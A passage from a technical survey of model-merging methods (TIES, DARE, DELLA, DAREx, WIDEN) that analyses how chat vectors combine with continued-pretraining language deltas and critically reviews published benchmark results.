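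The normalize switch also changes what a model's weight setting does. When the switch is on, lowering the chat vector's setting affects only the weights where both deltas contribute. Huang and colleagues stopped their model from switching to English by halving the chat vector, but a user who tries this by lowering the setting from 1 to 0.5 leaves most of the vector at full strength. Where only the chat vector contributes, the program multiplies its entry by 0.5 and then divides by 0.5, so weight 4 still changes by 0.0015. Where both deltas contribute, the new setting reduces the chat vector's share of the average, and weight 2 moves from −0.0105 to about −0.0137.

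Hugging Face's *Model merge*, the documentation for merging small adapters, describes two ways to elect a sign. The default compares total magnitude, and the alternative, frequency, counts how many deltas have each sign. Counting would stop one oversized delta from deciding every sign, but it needs at least three deltas, because with two every conflict is a tie.

Programs also differ in where they apply the trimming threshold. FusionBench flattens the whole model into one vector before trimming, so a layer that training barely changed may lose nearly all its entries. *mergekit* trims one matrix at a time and keeps the same share of entries in each. If a language delta and a chat vector are concentrated in different layers, the single threshold would preserve more of that difference, but it would also remove more of the small changes that might matter in a sensitive layer. Hugging Face's *PEFT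 welcomes new merging methods* describes another variant that replaces trimming with DARE's random dropping and keeps the other two steps.

### The choice of base model

TIES also depends on which model the user names as the base. Measured from the original base model, a continued-pretrained model and a chat model give two deltas, and the election takes place as in the example. But a chat vector can also be treated as an edit to the continued-pretrained model. With θ_CP as the base, the chat vector is the only delta. There is no disagreement to resolve, and the average of one entry is the entry itself, so TIES reduces to trimming:

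θ_new = θ_CP + λ·trim(τ)

In the example, this adds (−0.0020, −0.0010, 0, 0.0015, 0) to the complete language delta. The total change from the original base is then (0.028, −0.021, 0.015, 0.0035, 0.001), almost the same as the plain sum. The language delta stays intact and λ scales only the chat vector, so halving λ now halves the chat vector, as Huang and colleagues did. This seems the more sensible way to use TIES when combining a large language delta with a small chat vector, although it gives up sign election.

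It is easy to get this wrong in a merge file. *mergekit* subtracts the named base from every model in the list. If a user names θ_CP as the base and lists the published chat model, the delta is

θ_chat − θ_CP = τ − δ_lang

which contains the chat vector and also the removal of the language training. In the example, trimming this delta to three entries and adding it at λ = 1 leaves a total change from the original base of (−0.002, −0.001, 0.0001, 0.002, 0.001). That is close to the chat model, with almost nothing left of the language delta. To use the chat vector alone, the user has to build θ_CP + τ by plain addition first and then list that model. Arcee provides a tool, mergekit-multi, that chains merges in this way, with later ones using the results of earlier ones.

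Sometimes moving back towards the earlier model is the aim. Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, worked with LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, which combines the Mistral language model with an image encoder. Its training on images had weakened its reasoning on plain text. They ran *mergekit*'s TIES with the vision-language model as the base and the original Mistral as the only other model, and noted that with a single delta the election does nothing. (The formula in their main text subtracts the models in the opposite order, which would push the result away from Mistral, but the scores fit the set-up in their appendix.)

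At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 32.8% to 43.1%, above the original Mistral's 39.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the likeliest continuation of a passage, it rose from 59.7% to 64.2%, still below Mistral's 66.0%. Three of the five vision scores also improved. One of them, MMBench, rose from 40.6 to 66.3 at a coefficient of only 0.05. Such a large gain from such a small coefficient suggests that the unmerged model was mostly failing on something superficial, such as the format of its answers.

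At a coefficient of 0.5, four of the eight text scores were higher than Mistral's and the other four were less than a point lower, but accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about images, had fallen from 55.1% to 14.1%. Ratzlaff and colleagues trimmed the delta because they expected its largest entries to be the weights that mattered for language and that image training had damaged. Those entries could equally be the changes that image training needed most, and the collapse on GQA fits that explanation better. Trimming by size can't distinguish the two cases. Most of the benefit seems to have come from using a small coefficient.

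### A test on four African languages

In *DeltaMerge-LowRes*, Ha Xuan, Le and Tran-Truong (2026) tested TIES by merging a language delta and a task delta into the original base model. They wanted models that could do a task in a language that has few labelled examples. They trained the language deltas on raw text in Swahili (about 25 million tokens), Hausa (about 15 million), Amharic (about 8 million) and Yoruba (about 5 million). They trained each task delta on only 256 English examples. The tasks were classifying news, tagging names, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and summarizing text.

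Both models are small, and neither is a chat model. The first three tasks used XLM-R-base, an encoder that labels text but doesn't generate it. Summarization used mT5-base, an encoder-decoder that generates new text from an input text. The experiments covered Amharic on summarization only and the other three languages on all tasks.

The experiment compares five recipes built from the same deltas. One uses the task delta alone. Addition computes αδ_lang + βδ_task. The activation-guided recipe also adds the deltas, but with separate coefficients for each layer, set by how strongly each delta shifts that layer's activations on 50 unlabelled sentences. The sparsity-aware recipe keeps a weighted sum only at the 20% of weights where the two deltas are jointly largest. TIES trims each delta to its largest 20% of entries, then elects a sign for each weight. There are 158 scores, one for each combination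 of language, task, recipe and random seed.

The clearest result is on summarization, scored with chrF, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences a summary shares with a reference. TIES averaged 18.59, compared with 12.64 for addition and 13.80 for the task delta alone.

| Summarization, chrF | Task delta alone | Addition | Sparsity-aware | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
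| Swahili | 16.85 | 17.98 | 19.01 | 23.76 |
| Hausa | 17.30 | 14.45 | 17.20 | 21.19 |
| Amharic | 2.14 | 7.51 | 9.95 | 11.58 |
| Yoruba | 18.91 | 10.62 | 16.73 | 17.84 |

The sparsity-aware recipe, which prunes but does not elect signs, averaged 15.72, about halfway between addition and TIES. So pruning may account for around half of the gain over addition. The rest could come from sign election or from giving each delta its own threshold, since TIES differs from the sparsity-aware recipe in both. The largest relative gain was in Amharic, where the English task delta alone was almost useless. The score there, 11.58, is still low, and Ha Xuan and colleagues warn that such summaries may contain invented content.

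The exception is Yoruba, where adding the language delta cut the score from 18.91 to 10.62. TIES recovered most of the loss but still scored 1.07 points below the task delta alone. Ha Xuan and colleagues suspect that the language delta was noisy, because Yoruba had the least text. A shortage of text can't be the whole explanation, because addition also hurt Hausa but helped Amharic, even though Hausa had about twice as much text.

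The comparison also uses three training runs each for TIES and the sparsity-aware recipe on summarization, but only one each for addition and the task delta alone. The reported confidence intervals of about one point account only for the choice of test examples. Within each language, the three TIES runs differ by at most 1.6 points. If the other recipes vary by similar amounts, the advantages in Amharic, Hausa and Swahili are real, and the small deficit in Yoruba could be chance.

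A more serious problem for chat vectors is that addition in this experiment is a weighted average. The coefficients α and β sum to 1, so at least one delta is applied at half strength or less, while the task delta alone is applied at full strength. Addition may have done poorly partly because the task delta was scaled down. The experiment did not include the plain sum that Huang and colleagues used, with both coefficients at 1.

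On the other tasks the gains were small or absent. TIES averaged 22.05 out of 100 on question answering, compared with 21.26 for addition and 19.73 for the task delta alone, but each individual score is uncertain by about four points either way. On classification and name tagging, TIES was slightly worse than the task delta alone. It found more of the names in a text (80.2% against 77.0%) but also marked more false ones. The average gap between confidence and accuracy in news classification narrowed from 13.8 points to 9.3 with TIES and 8.9 with the sparsity-aware recipe.

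Across 31 matched comparisons, addition beat the task delta alone 22 times and TIES beat it 14 times. TIES still had the larger average gain, 0.99 points against 0.22, because it won by large margins on summarization. Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest that conflicts between the deltas do more damage in text generation than in labelling, because generation needs both deltas at every word. This fits the results and would be encouraging for using TIES on chat models, which also generate text, but they call it a hypothesis that these experiments can't test on their own. They also didn't compare any of the merges with ordinary training on the language and then the task.

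The deltas differ from those in a chat vector merge. Ha Xuan and colleagues trained both their language and task deltas with LoRA, which restricts the change in each matrix to the product of two thin matrices, and they used the same rank and learning rate throughout. The two deltas are therefore probably much closer in size than a chat vector and a language delta from full continued pretraining. Sign election handles conflicts best when the entries are similar in size, so the results may overstate what TIES would do for a chat vector a tenth the size of the other delta.

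## DARE: random dropping and rescaling

DARE ("drop and rescale") drops entries from each delta at random instead of by size, then scales up the rest to compensate. Like TIES, it needs no data or training.

### The algorithm

For each entry δ of a delta, DARE draws a random number m, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It replaces the entry with

δ̂ = (1 − m)·δ/(1 − p)

At a drop rate p of 0.9, an entry of 0.002 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.020 the tenth time. Its average over many draws is the original entry:

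E[δ̂] = p·0 + (1 − p)·δ/(1 − p) = δ

Each output of a linear layer with inputs xⱼ is the sum of (wⱼ + δⱼ)xⱼ over the inputs. This sum is linear in the delta, so dropping and rescaling leave the layer's expected output unchanged. Yu and colleagues gave this as the reason DARE works. The proof covers only a single linear layer, because in a whole network the random errors pass through nonlinear functions, which don't preserve averages.

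DARE resembles dropout, a training method that zeroes random activations and rescales the others. Dropout picks new activations to zero at every training step, so its errors average out, but DARE picks which deltas to drop only once, so the merged model keeps the resulting errors.

### What the expectation hides

The size of those errors depends on the variance:

Var(δ̂) = (1 − p)·δ²/(1 − p)² − δ² = δ²·p/(1 − p)

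At p = 0.9 the variance is 9δ², so the standard deviation is three times the entry's magnitude. The table gives standard deviations for an entry of 0.002, which is near the upper end for supervised fine-tuning, and an entry of 0.03, which continued pretraining can reach.

| Entry | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0007 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

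Dropping a tenth of the large entries therefore creates more noise than dropping nine tenths of the small ones.

A layer can average out much of this noise because it sums over thousands of inputs. If cⱼ = δⱼxⱼ is the part of the output change that comes from input j, the error in the output has variance p/(1 − p)·Σcⱼ². If all n contributions have the same size and sign, the noise at p = 0.9 is 3/√n of the change that the delta makes, or about 4% with 5,000 inputs. If their signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the noise is about three times as large as the change. In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) derive the same growth with p for wide layers. They criticize the original proof because it considers only the average error over random drops, although DARE is applied only once.

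### Overlap between deltas

If two deltas each go through DARE at p = 0.9, only 1% of weights keep an entry from both. Yu and colleagues expected this to reduce interference, and the review *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems* (2025) gives the same explanation.

The explanation is doubtful for a plain sum. Every entry keeps its expected value, so entries of 0.0030 and −0.0028 still add up to 0.0002 on average. In the quadratic approximation of the loss, the interaction term τ₁ᵀHτ₂ also keeps its expected value, because entries are dropped independently in the two deltas. Dropping only adds noise, which raises the expected loss by ½·p/(1 − p)·ΣHᵢᵢδᵢ² for each delta. As far as this approximation holds, DARE makes a plain sum slightly worse on average.

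Overlap matters more when a merge uses sign election. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models from Liquid AI, uses the name DARE-linear for a plain sum after dropping, and DARE-TIES for the variant of TIES with random dropping in place of trimming. (In the original experiments, DARE ran first and all of TIES followed, so trimming mostly removed entries that were already zero.)

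Suppose two deltas have entries a and b with opposite signs at some weight, and a is larger in magnitude. Sign election without pruning returns a and discards b. With DARE at p = 0.9, both entries survive in only 1% of draws, and the expected result is a + 0.9b. Where the signs agree, the expected result is 0.95(a + b), compared with the average (a + b)/2 without pruning. In the earlier example, TIES discarded a chat entry of −0.0020 because the language entry was 0.030. DARE-TIES would give 0.0282 on average, almost the same as the plain sum of 0.028. At high drop rates, DARE therefore largely removes the effect of sign election. A single draw can still be far from the average, since a surviving language entry would be rescaled to 0.30.

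### How much of a delta can go

Yu and colleagues tested drop rates up to 99% on the Wizard models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters and were fine-tuned from Llama models for instruction following, mathematics and code. They also tested two small encoders, BERT and RoBERTa. Most models performed about as well as before with 90% of the delta dropped. At 99%, WizardMath-70B still did well on GSM8K, but the 7B and 13B versions failed. Yu and colleagues concluded that larger models tolerate higher drop rates.

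Wider layers can't fully explain this. The layers of Llama 2 70B are only two to three times as wide as those of the 7B model, which would reduce the relative noise by a factor of about 1.5, but raising the drop rate from 90% to 99% increases it by a factor of 3.3.

The instruction-following model, WizardLM-70B, was an exception. At a drop rate of 90%, it got much worse on AlpacaEval, in which a grader compares a model's answers with reference answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that following instructions requires more of the delta's entries to work together. Of their tests, AlpacaEval is the closest to what chat vectors are used for, so 90% may well be too high for chat vectors.

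Later tests were less favourable even in mathematics. Deng and colleagues dropped 95% of the deltas from several mathematics models. GSM8K accuracy fell from 65.5% to 58.2% for MetaMath-7B, from 58.3% to 37.3% for Abel-7B, and from 42.0% to zero for a model built on Qwen2-0.5B. At a 99% drop rate, all three models and a 13B model scored zero.

Rescaling is essential at these rates. Without it, dropping a share p of the entries multiplies the delta by 1 − p on average, so a 90% drop leaves a tenth of the intended change. Yu and colleagues compared WizardMath-7B's activations before and after dropping. With rescaling, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 in every layer at a drop rate of 90%. Without rescaling, it was about 0.85 at 50% and 0.68 at 90%. In *DELLA-Merging*, Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024) measured how rescaling affects fine-tuned models' scores. At a drop rate of 50%, the score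 was 47.3 with rescaling and 33.7 without it. At 90%, the scores were 46.4 and 0, respectively.

The same factor is harmful when only the largest entries are kept. Yu and colleagues tried this on 7B models at a drop rate of 70%, and rescaling cut the GSM8K score from 46.70 to 0.37. If a delta's entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 30% hold about 58% of their total magnitude, so multiplying them by 1/0.3 nearly doubles the original total.

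### Merging WizardLM, WizardMath and a code model

For the merging tests, Yu and colleagues used three models fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B: WizardLM for instructions, WizardMath for math, and llama-2-13b-code-alpaca for code. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions. Each cell below gives the score without DARE, then with it.

| Merge | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
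| Task arithmetic, instructions + mathematics | 67.0 → 67.5 | 66.3 → 66.3 | 28.7 → 26.8 |
| Task arithmetic, instructions + code | 68.1 → 67.8 | – | 31.7 → 36.0 |
| Task arithmetic, mathematics + code | – | 64.7 → 65.1 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| Task arithmetic, all three | 69.0 → 69.3 | 58.5 → 56.5 | 18.3 → 23.2 |
| TIES, instructions + mathematics | 68.6 → 68.7 | 15.8 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 36.6 |
| TIES, instructions + code | 63.6 → 67.2 | – | 0.0 → 18.3 |
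| TIES, mathematics + code | – | 63.2 → 64.8 | 9.8 → 10.4 |
| TIES, all three | 65.9 → 72.5 | 62.6 → 58.0 | 22.0 → 29.3 |

With task arithmetic, DARE changed most scores by no more than two points. The two largest gains, both on HumanEval, amount to seven and eight more problems solved out of 164. DARE also lowered some scores, including GSM8K in both merges of all three models. These results give little evidence that random dropping helps a plain sum, which fits the argument from expected values.

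The gains with TIES are larger, but most of them recover performance that TIES had lost. DARE raised the instructions and mathematics merge from 15.8 to 36.2 on GSM8K, where task arithmetic scored 66.3 without any dropping. It raised the instructions and code merge from 0.0 to 18.3 on HumanEval, where task arithmetic scored 31.7. On MBPP, another Python test, the same merge rose from 0.0 to 26.4, against 32.4 for task arithmetic. DARE-TIES compares best with task arithmetic on the merge of all three, where it scores clearly higher on AlpacaEval and HumanEval.

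Yu and colleagues blame TIES's poor results on the trimming step because it removes useful small entries. Deep and colleagues, who merged the same three models, found evidence against the sign election instead. Their trimmed merge of the instruction and code models scored 9.6 on MBPP with sign election and 34.6 without it. With no pruning, the scores were 0 and 33.2. WizardLM's delta is much larger than the code model's (their 90th percentiles are about 0.0016 and 0.00003), so it determines the sign of nearly every entry where the two disagree.

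But lost knowledge from the code model can't alone explain a score of zero, since WizardLM by itself scores 36.6 on HumanEval and 34.0 on MBPP. Deep and colleagues found that the outputs of their low-scoring TIES merge read more like chat than structured code, so the tests probably couldn't run many of them. Sign election isn't the only cause, because their unpruned merge of all three models scored 0 on MBPP with and without it.

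WizardLM's coding ability also weakens one of the original paper's main results. Yu and colleagues report that merging improved on the code model's MBPP score by 19.57%, from 27.6 to 33.0, but WizardLM already scored above 33.0 before the merge. On the encoders, adding DARE to five merging methods changed average performance by between −0.03% and +0.84%. Yu and colleagues also used DARE at a drop rate of 0.5 to build a 7B model that topped its size class on the Open LLM Leaderboard in January 2024. It averaged 75.49, compared with 75.29 for the better of the two models it was merged from.

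### Where DARE fails

DARE failed most clearly on WizardCoder-Python-13B, which its developers fine-tuned from a Code Llama model. Meta had made that Code Llama model by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Yu and colleagues computed WizardCoder's delta against Llama 2, so the delta included all of that code training. Dropping only 10% of the delta's entries cut the HumanEval score from 63.41 to 0.0 and the MBPP score from 55.4 to 0.0.

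The delta was far too large for DARE. Its 90th percentile was about 0.038, compared with 0.00018 when Yu and colleagues measured the same model against Code Llama. The unpruned model is identical in both cases, so whether DARE destroys it can depend entirely on which base model the user chooses. The researchers conclude that DARE works when the delta's entries are within about 0.002 and may fail otherwise.

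Dropping an entry resets that weight to its Llama 2 value, from before the code training, while the other weights stay adapted to that training. This can do a lot of damage, as another of their experiments suggests. When they set a random 10% of the fine-tuned weights to zero, instead of to their base values, WizardMath-13B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.22% to 0.38%. Models seem unable to tolerate changes of that size in even a random tenth of their weights.

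Deng and colleagues found the same limit in a mathematics model whose training included Proof-Pile-2, a large collection of mathematical text. The entries in the model's weight delta had an average magnitude of 0.017, about 24 times that of MetaMath-7B's. GSM8K accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.0% at a drop rate of 10% and to zero at 30%.

The variance formula roughly accounts for the difference between these two models. Multiplying the average magnitude by √(p/(1 − p)) gives noise of 0.003 for MetaMath-7B at a drop rate of 95%, where the model lost 7 points, and 0.007 at 99%, where it scored zero. For the model with the large delta, the noise is 0.006 at 10%, where the model lost 13.5 points, and 0.011 at 30%, where it scored zero. No exact threshold applies to every model, since WizardMath-7B already scored zero at about 0.004.

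With the large delta, keeping the largest entries worked much better than random dropping. Accuracy was 61.0% at a drop rate of 30% and 47.5% at 50%. WANDA, which scores each entry by its magnitude times the size of the activations it acts on, had an accuracy of 54.5% at a drop rate of 50%. Both methods fell to about 32% accuracy at a drop rate of 60%, so TIES's usual setting, which removes 80% of entries, would probably also be too severe. The same limit can apply to language deltas from continued pretraining.

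### Which kind of randomness matters

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, explain DARE by its effect on the loss instead of on a layer's outputs. For a small edit, the change in loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ Σ gᵢ(δ̂ᵢ − δᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. Let G be the sum of all the products gᵢδᵢ. If the choice of entries to drop is unrelated to these products, the dropped entries contribute about −pG. Each remaining entry grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so together they contribute about +pG, and the two parts cancel.

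The same argument works if the selected entries are multiplied by some number k instead of being set to zero, and the others by (1 − kp)/(1 − p). DARE is the case k = 0. Tang and colleagues found that other values also preserved performance, including some negative ones, which flip the signs of the selected entries. This seems to contradict the earlier experiment in which flipping the signs of large entries hurt performance. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues enlarge the other entries to compensate. Without that compensation, flipping a random share p of the entries multiplies the average delta by 1 − 2p.

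They then used Llama 3 8B Instruct to test which part of the procedure has to be random. In the first test, they multiplied all negative entries by k and all positive ones by the compensating factor. GSM8K accuracy stayed between 74% and 76%, about the same as with random selection. In the second test, they chose the entries by the sign of gᵢδᵢ. Accuracy was 26.8% at k = 0.9 and almost zero at the other five values they tried, between 0.5 and 1.5. The selection apparently does not have to be random, as long as it is unrelated to whether a change in that entry would raise or lower the loss.

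The second test also reveals a problem with the explanation. When k is above 1, the formula predicts an improvement, because this selection enlarges the changes that lower the loss and shrinks those that raise it. Yet accuracy fell to 0.15% at k = 1.1, where the selected entries grew by only 10%. Small coordinated changes can evidently do great damage that a linear estimate doesn't capture. The cancellation argument also doesn't depend on the size of the delta, so the variance is still needed to explain why WizardCoder failed.

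### DELLA

DELLA is a compromise between random dropping and trimming by size. It ranks the entries in each row of a weight matrix by magnitude and gives larger entries a lower drop probability. The probabilities rise in equal steps from p − ε/2 for the largest entry to about p + ε/2 for the smallest, where ε sets the width of the range. To preserve the expected value of each entry, DELLA multiplies those that survive by 1/(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the entry's drop probability. It then elects signs and averages as TIES does.

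This reduces the noise in the largest entries. With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, the variance of the largest entry falls from 2.3δ² under DARE to 1.5δ², while the variance of the smallest rises to 4δ².

Deep and colleagues compared DARE with other pruning methods on the same three Wizard-based experts. Each merge's score is its average over whichever of AlpacaEval, GSM8K and MBPP apply to it.

| Pruning | Instructions + mathematics | Instructions + code | Mathematics + code | All three |
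|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sign election: none | 69.9 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| With sign election: trimming (TIES) | 72.2 | 43.5 | 43.4 | 57.2 |
| With sign election: DARE | 72.3 | 56.1 | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| With sign election: DELLA | 72.9 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |
| No sign election: none | 69.5 | 50.2 | 29.6 | 39.3 |
| No sign election: DARE | 68.9 | 50.3 | 27.9 | 49.4 |
| No sign election: DELLA | 70.2 | 50.2 | 28.6 | 58.0 |

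DELLA-Merging reports that DELLA beats merging without pruning by 11.1 points on average. Most of this gain comes from the two unpruned merges that scored 0 on MBPP. Without sign election, neither DARE nor DELLA improved much on the unpruned merge for any pair of models. DELLA's average lead over DARE with sign election is 1.2 points. This lead is weak evidence that ranking by magnitude helps, because the comparison uses the best settings found for each method and DELLA has one more setting to tune.

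The results are more favourable to combining random dropping with sign election. Adding the election to DARE raised AlpacaEval scores by 9 to 14 points in the three merges that included WizardLM. But the election favours the signs of WizardLM's delta, which is large. If a chat vector were merged with a large language delta, the election would mostly pick the language delta's signs over the chat vector's.

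### DAREx

Deng and colleagues propose two changes to DARE, which they call DAREx. The first, DAREx-q, multiplies the surviving entries by 1/q instead of 1/(1 − p), with q larger than 1 − p. This makes the delta a little too small on average but reduces the noise. For an output whose contributions cⱼ sum to S and whose squares sum to V, the expected squared error is lowest at

q = (1 − p) + p·V/S²

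DARE's own factor is nearly right when the contributions mostly add up, because V/S² is then small, but a smaller factor is better when they mostly cancel. For BERT at a drop rate of 99%, Deng and colleagues found that the best q was about 0.018 on a grammaticality test and 0.033 on a sentiment test, which gives factors of about 56 and 30 instead of DARE's 100.

They choose q either by accuracy on labelled examples or by running one batch of text through the original and pruned models and minimizing the difference between their last-layer outputs. The second method needs no labels and worked nearly as well. At a drop rate of 99%, a q chosen on labelled examples raised BERT's sentiment accuracy from 51.0% to 85.6%, compared with 90.3% before pruning. MetaMath-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from zero to 34.9%, still far below the original 65.5%. At a drop rate of 95%, it rose only from DARE's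 58.2% to 59.1%.

All of these experiments pruned single models, so they don't show how DAREx affects a merge. Using a single q for the whole model is equivalent to ordinary DARE with a coefficient of (1 − p)/q, which is about 0.56 when q = 0.018 and the drop rate is 99%. Anyone who tunes the coefficient in a DARE merge is therefore already making the same adjustment. Deng and colleagues also tested a separate q for each layer, which helped the encoders but generally not the larger language models.

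The second change, DAREx-L2, applies during fine-tuning. The usual optimizer for language models pulls every weight slightly towards zero. DAREx-L2 makes it pull towards the pretrained value instead, which keeps the delta small. A RoBERTa model trained this way scored 92.9% on sentiment before dropping and 92.0% after 99% of its delta was dropped. An ordinarily trained model scored 51.8% after the same dropping. This would suit developers who train their own chat model and plan to merge it, but it can't be applied to a chat vector from a model that Meta or Mistral has already released.

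## Combining a chat vector with a continued-pretraining delta

Adding a chat vector to a continued-pretrained model is harder than merging fine-tuned models, because the language delta is much larger than the chat vector and far more easily damaged by pruning.

### How unequal the two deltas are

The earlier figures from Yu and colleagues, about 0.002 for fine-tuning and 0.03 for continued pretraining, were rough. *Extend Model Merging from Fine-Tuned to Pre-Trained Large Language Models* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured both deltas using Qwen1.5-Chat, Alibaba's chat model, and Sailor, a model for South-East Asian languages built by continuing the pretraining of Qwen1.5. At 14 billion parameters, 80% of the chat vector's entries lie within 0.00043 of zero, while 80% of the language delta's entries lie within 0.0078, a range 18 times as wide. At 7 billion parameters, the ratio is 13.

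A shared coefficient can't correct for the language delta's larger size, because lowering it also shrinks the chat vector. A shared magnitude threshold is worse, because keeping the largest 20% of all entries in the two 14B deltas would require a threshold of about 0.005, which would remove nearly the whole chat vector. TIES trims each delta separately, but the language delta still determines the result of nearly every sign election. With DARE at a shared drop rate, the language delta gets about 18 times as much noise as the chat vector, which is the same problem that ruined WizardCoder.

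Separate settings for each delta would solve these problems but add more settings to tune. They would not stop the two deltas' activations from interfering with each other.

### Merging Qwen1.5-Chat with Sailor

In 2024, Yu and colleagues merged the two models at both sizes and scored the results on two sets of tests. The first is the Open LLM Leaderboard's six tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. They call its average instruction following, although none of the six checks whether a model follows instructions. The second set covers Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Javanese, and its average combines 13 scores, six from tests in which the model writes an answer from a passage and seven from multiple-choice tests. The last two columns below average these two groups separately for the 14B models.

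| 14B model | Leaderboard | South-East Asian tests | Written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 (base model) | 66.65 | 59.12 | 67.8 | 51.7 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat | 68.08 | 53.74 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Sailor | 64.02 | 59.90 | 65.2 | 55.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 66.30 | 40.72 | 19.9 | 58.6 |
| SLERP | 67.59 | 49.52 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| TIES | 49.56 | 27.55 | 5.1 | 46.8 |
| Breadcrumbs | 51.72 | 28.69 | 8.1 | 46.3 |
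| WIDEN | 66.75 | 59.67 | 63.6 | 56.3 |

Task arithmetic kept most of the chat model's leaderboard score but scored 19 points below Sailor on the South-East Asian tests. Breadcrumbs, which drops the smallest and the very largest entries of each delta, was the best of the pruning methods but did badly on both sets of tests. WIDEN, the researchers' own method, came within 1.33 points of the chat model on the leaderboard and within 0.23 points of Sailor on the South-East Asian tests.

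In the last two columns, task arithmetic has the highest multiple-choice average in the table, above both of the models it merged, and its entire loss is on written answers. It also scored below both models on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution. So the merged model could apparently still read the languages but no longer wrote short, correct answers. Some of this may be due to style, because the written-answer tests penalize a right answer inside a longer sentence. Qwen1.5-Chat scored 16 points below its base model on them.

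More seriously, the unmerged base model did about as well as the best merge. Qwen1.5-14B scored 66.65 and 59.12, and WIDEN scored 66.75 and 59.67. Sailor's extra pretraining had raised the South-East Asian average by only 0.78 points, so there was hardly any measured ability to transfer. A merge could match Sailor just by undoing the harm chat training did to short answers.

The researchers also tuned the competing methods only a little. They tried task arithmetic only with both coefficients at 0.5 or both at 1, so the results are evidence against using the same coefficient for both deltas, but not against adding deltas in general.

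To see why the pruning methods failed, Yu and colleagues pruned Sailor-7B on its own and tested it in Vietnamese. Random dropping with DARE cut exact-match accuracy on written answers from 53.8% to 47.6% at a drop rate of 10%, and to 5.9% at 30%. Keeping the largest entries did much less harm, leaving accuracy at 52.4% at a drop rate of 30% and 49.2% at 50%, but accuracy fell to 13.8% at 80%, the usual setting for TIES. A language delta from heavy continued pretraining is evidently much less redundant than a delta from fine-tuning.

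The TIES merges kept between 50% and 90% of the entries, so pruning alone can't explain why they collapsed. Averaging may be part of the reason. With that many entries left, most language entries fall on a weight that also has a chat entry, so TIES roughly halves them where the signs agree and keeps them whole where they don't. If the deltas are unrelated, the signs agree about half the time, so each language entry is in effect multiplied by 0.5 or 1 at random. The standard deviation of that multiplier is a third of its mean, the same ratio as for DARE at a drop rate of 10%, which was enough to lower Sailor's score by 6 points.

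### How WIDEN sets its coefficients

WIDEN replaces the shared coefficient with one for each column of each weight matrix, and it needs only the weights to compute them. It first splits every column into its length m and its direction D, a vector of length 1. For each trained model, it then measures how far column j has moved from the base model:

Δmⱼ = |mⱼ − mⱼ,base|

ΔDⱼ = 1 − cos(Dⱼ, Dⱼ,base)

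Next, it ranks the columns of a matrix within each model by how much they changed, with separate rankings for length and direction. If there are k columns, the one that changed least gets a score of 1/k and the one that changed most gets 1.

A softmax then turns the scores of the different models into coefficients. With a chat score r and a language score s for the same column, the chat vector's coefficient is

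eʳ / (eʳ + eˢ)

and the language delta gets the rest. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so each coefficient is between 0.27 and 0.73. Finally, a calibration step raises a coefficient to 1 if the column's score is more than t times the average score. WIDEN averages the length and direction coefficients, multiplies each delta's column by the result, and adds the columns to the base model.

Suppose a column scores 0.9 in the chat model and 0.3 in Sailor, for both length and direction. The softmax gives coefficients of 0.65 and 0.35. With t = 1, calibration raises the chat coefficient to 1 and leaves Sailor's at 0.35.

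Ranking removes the size mismatch from the coefficients because a rank depends only on the order of the changes within one model. If every change in Sailor were ten times as large, the ranks would be the same. A column where the chat vector is unusually large compared with its other columns can therefore get a high coefficient, even if the language delta's change there is many times larger. However, WIDEN still adds the deltas at their original sizes, so the language delta makes up nearly all of the total change.

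Removing the ranking alone also made clearly less difference than removing the column split or the score calibration. The full method scored 73% higher on the South-East Asian tests than a version without calibration. This may be because calibration makes the merge stronger. The average score is about 0.5, so t = 1 raises the top half of the columns to 1, while t = 2, the only other value the researchers tried, raises none. If the two models' ranks are unrelated, t = 1 lifts the average coefficient from 0.5 to about 0.7. The researchers did not test task arithmetic with both coefficients at 0.7, so it isn't clear how much WIDEN gains from choosing columns well.

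The results at 7B are weaker. WIDEN scored 58.97 on the leaderboard, against 61.72 for the chat model, and 56.27 on the South-East Asian tests, against 58.52 for Sailor. On GSM8K it scored more than 9 points below the chat model. It also scored below the base model on the leaderboard (62.14) and barely above it on the South-East Asian tests (55.63). WIDEN still beat every other merge on the South-East Asian tests by at least 5 points.

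Later comparisons have not confirmed the gain because they did not test WIDEN. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 base models to Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish with about 3.5 billion tokens each. They merged the adapted models with the official chat models using plain averaging, task arithmetic, DARE and Breadcrumbs, and concluded that merging gives effective instruction following in the new languages.

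In *OptiMer*, Song and Utiyama (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B separately on a billion tokens each of Japanese, Chinese, mathematics and code, then merged combinations of the resulting deltas with Gemma's chat vector. At equal weights, TIES had the lowest average score of four methods in all three combinations, which fits the Sailor results. For Japanese and mathematics, TIES averaged 52.66, task arithmetic 60.59, and a plain sum after random dropping 67.65.

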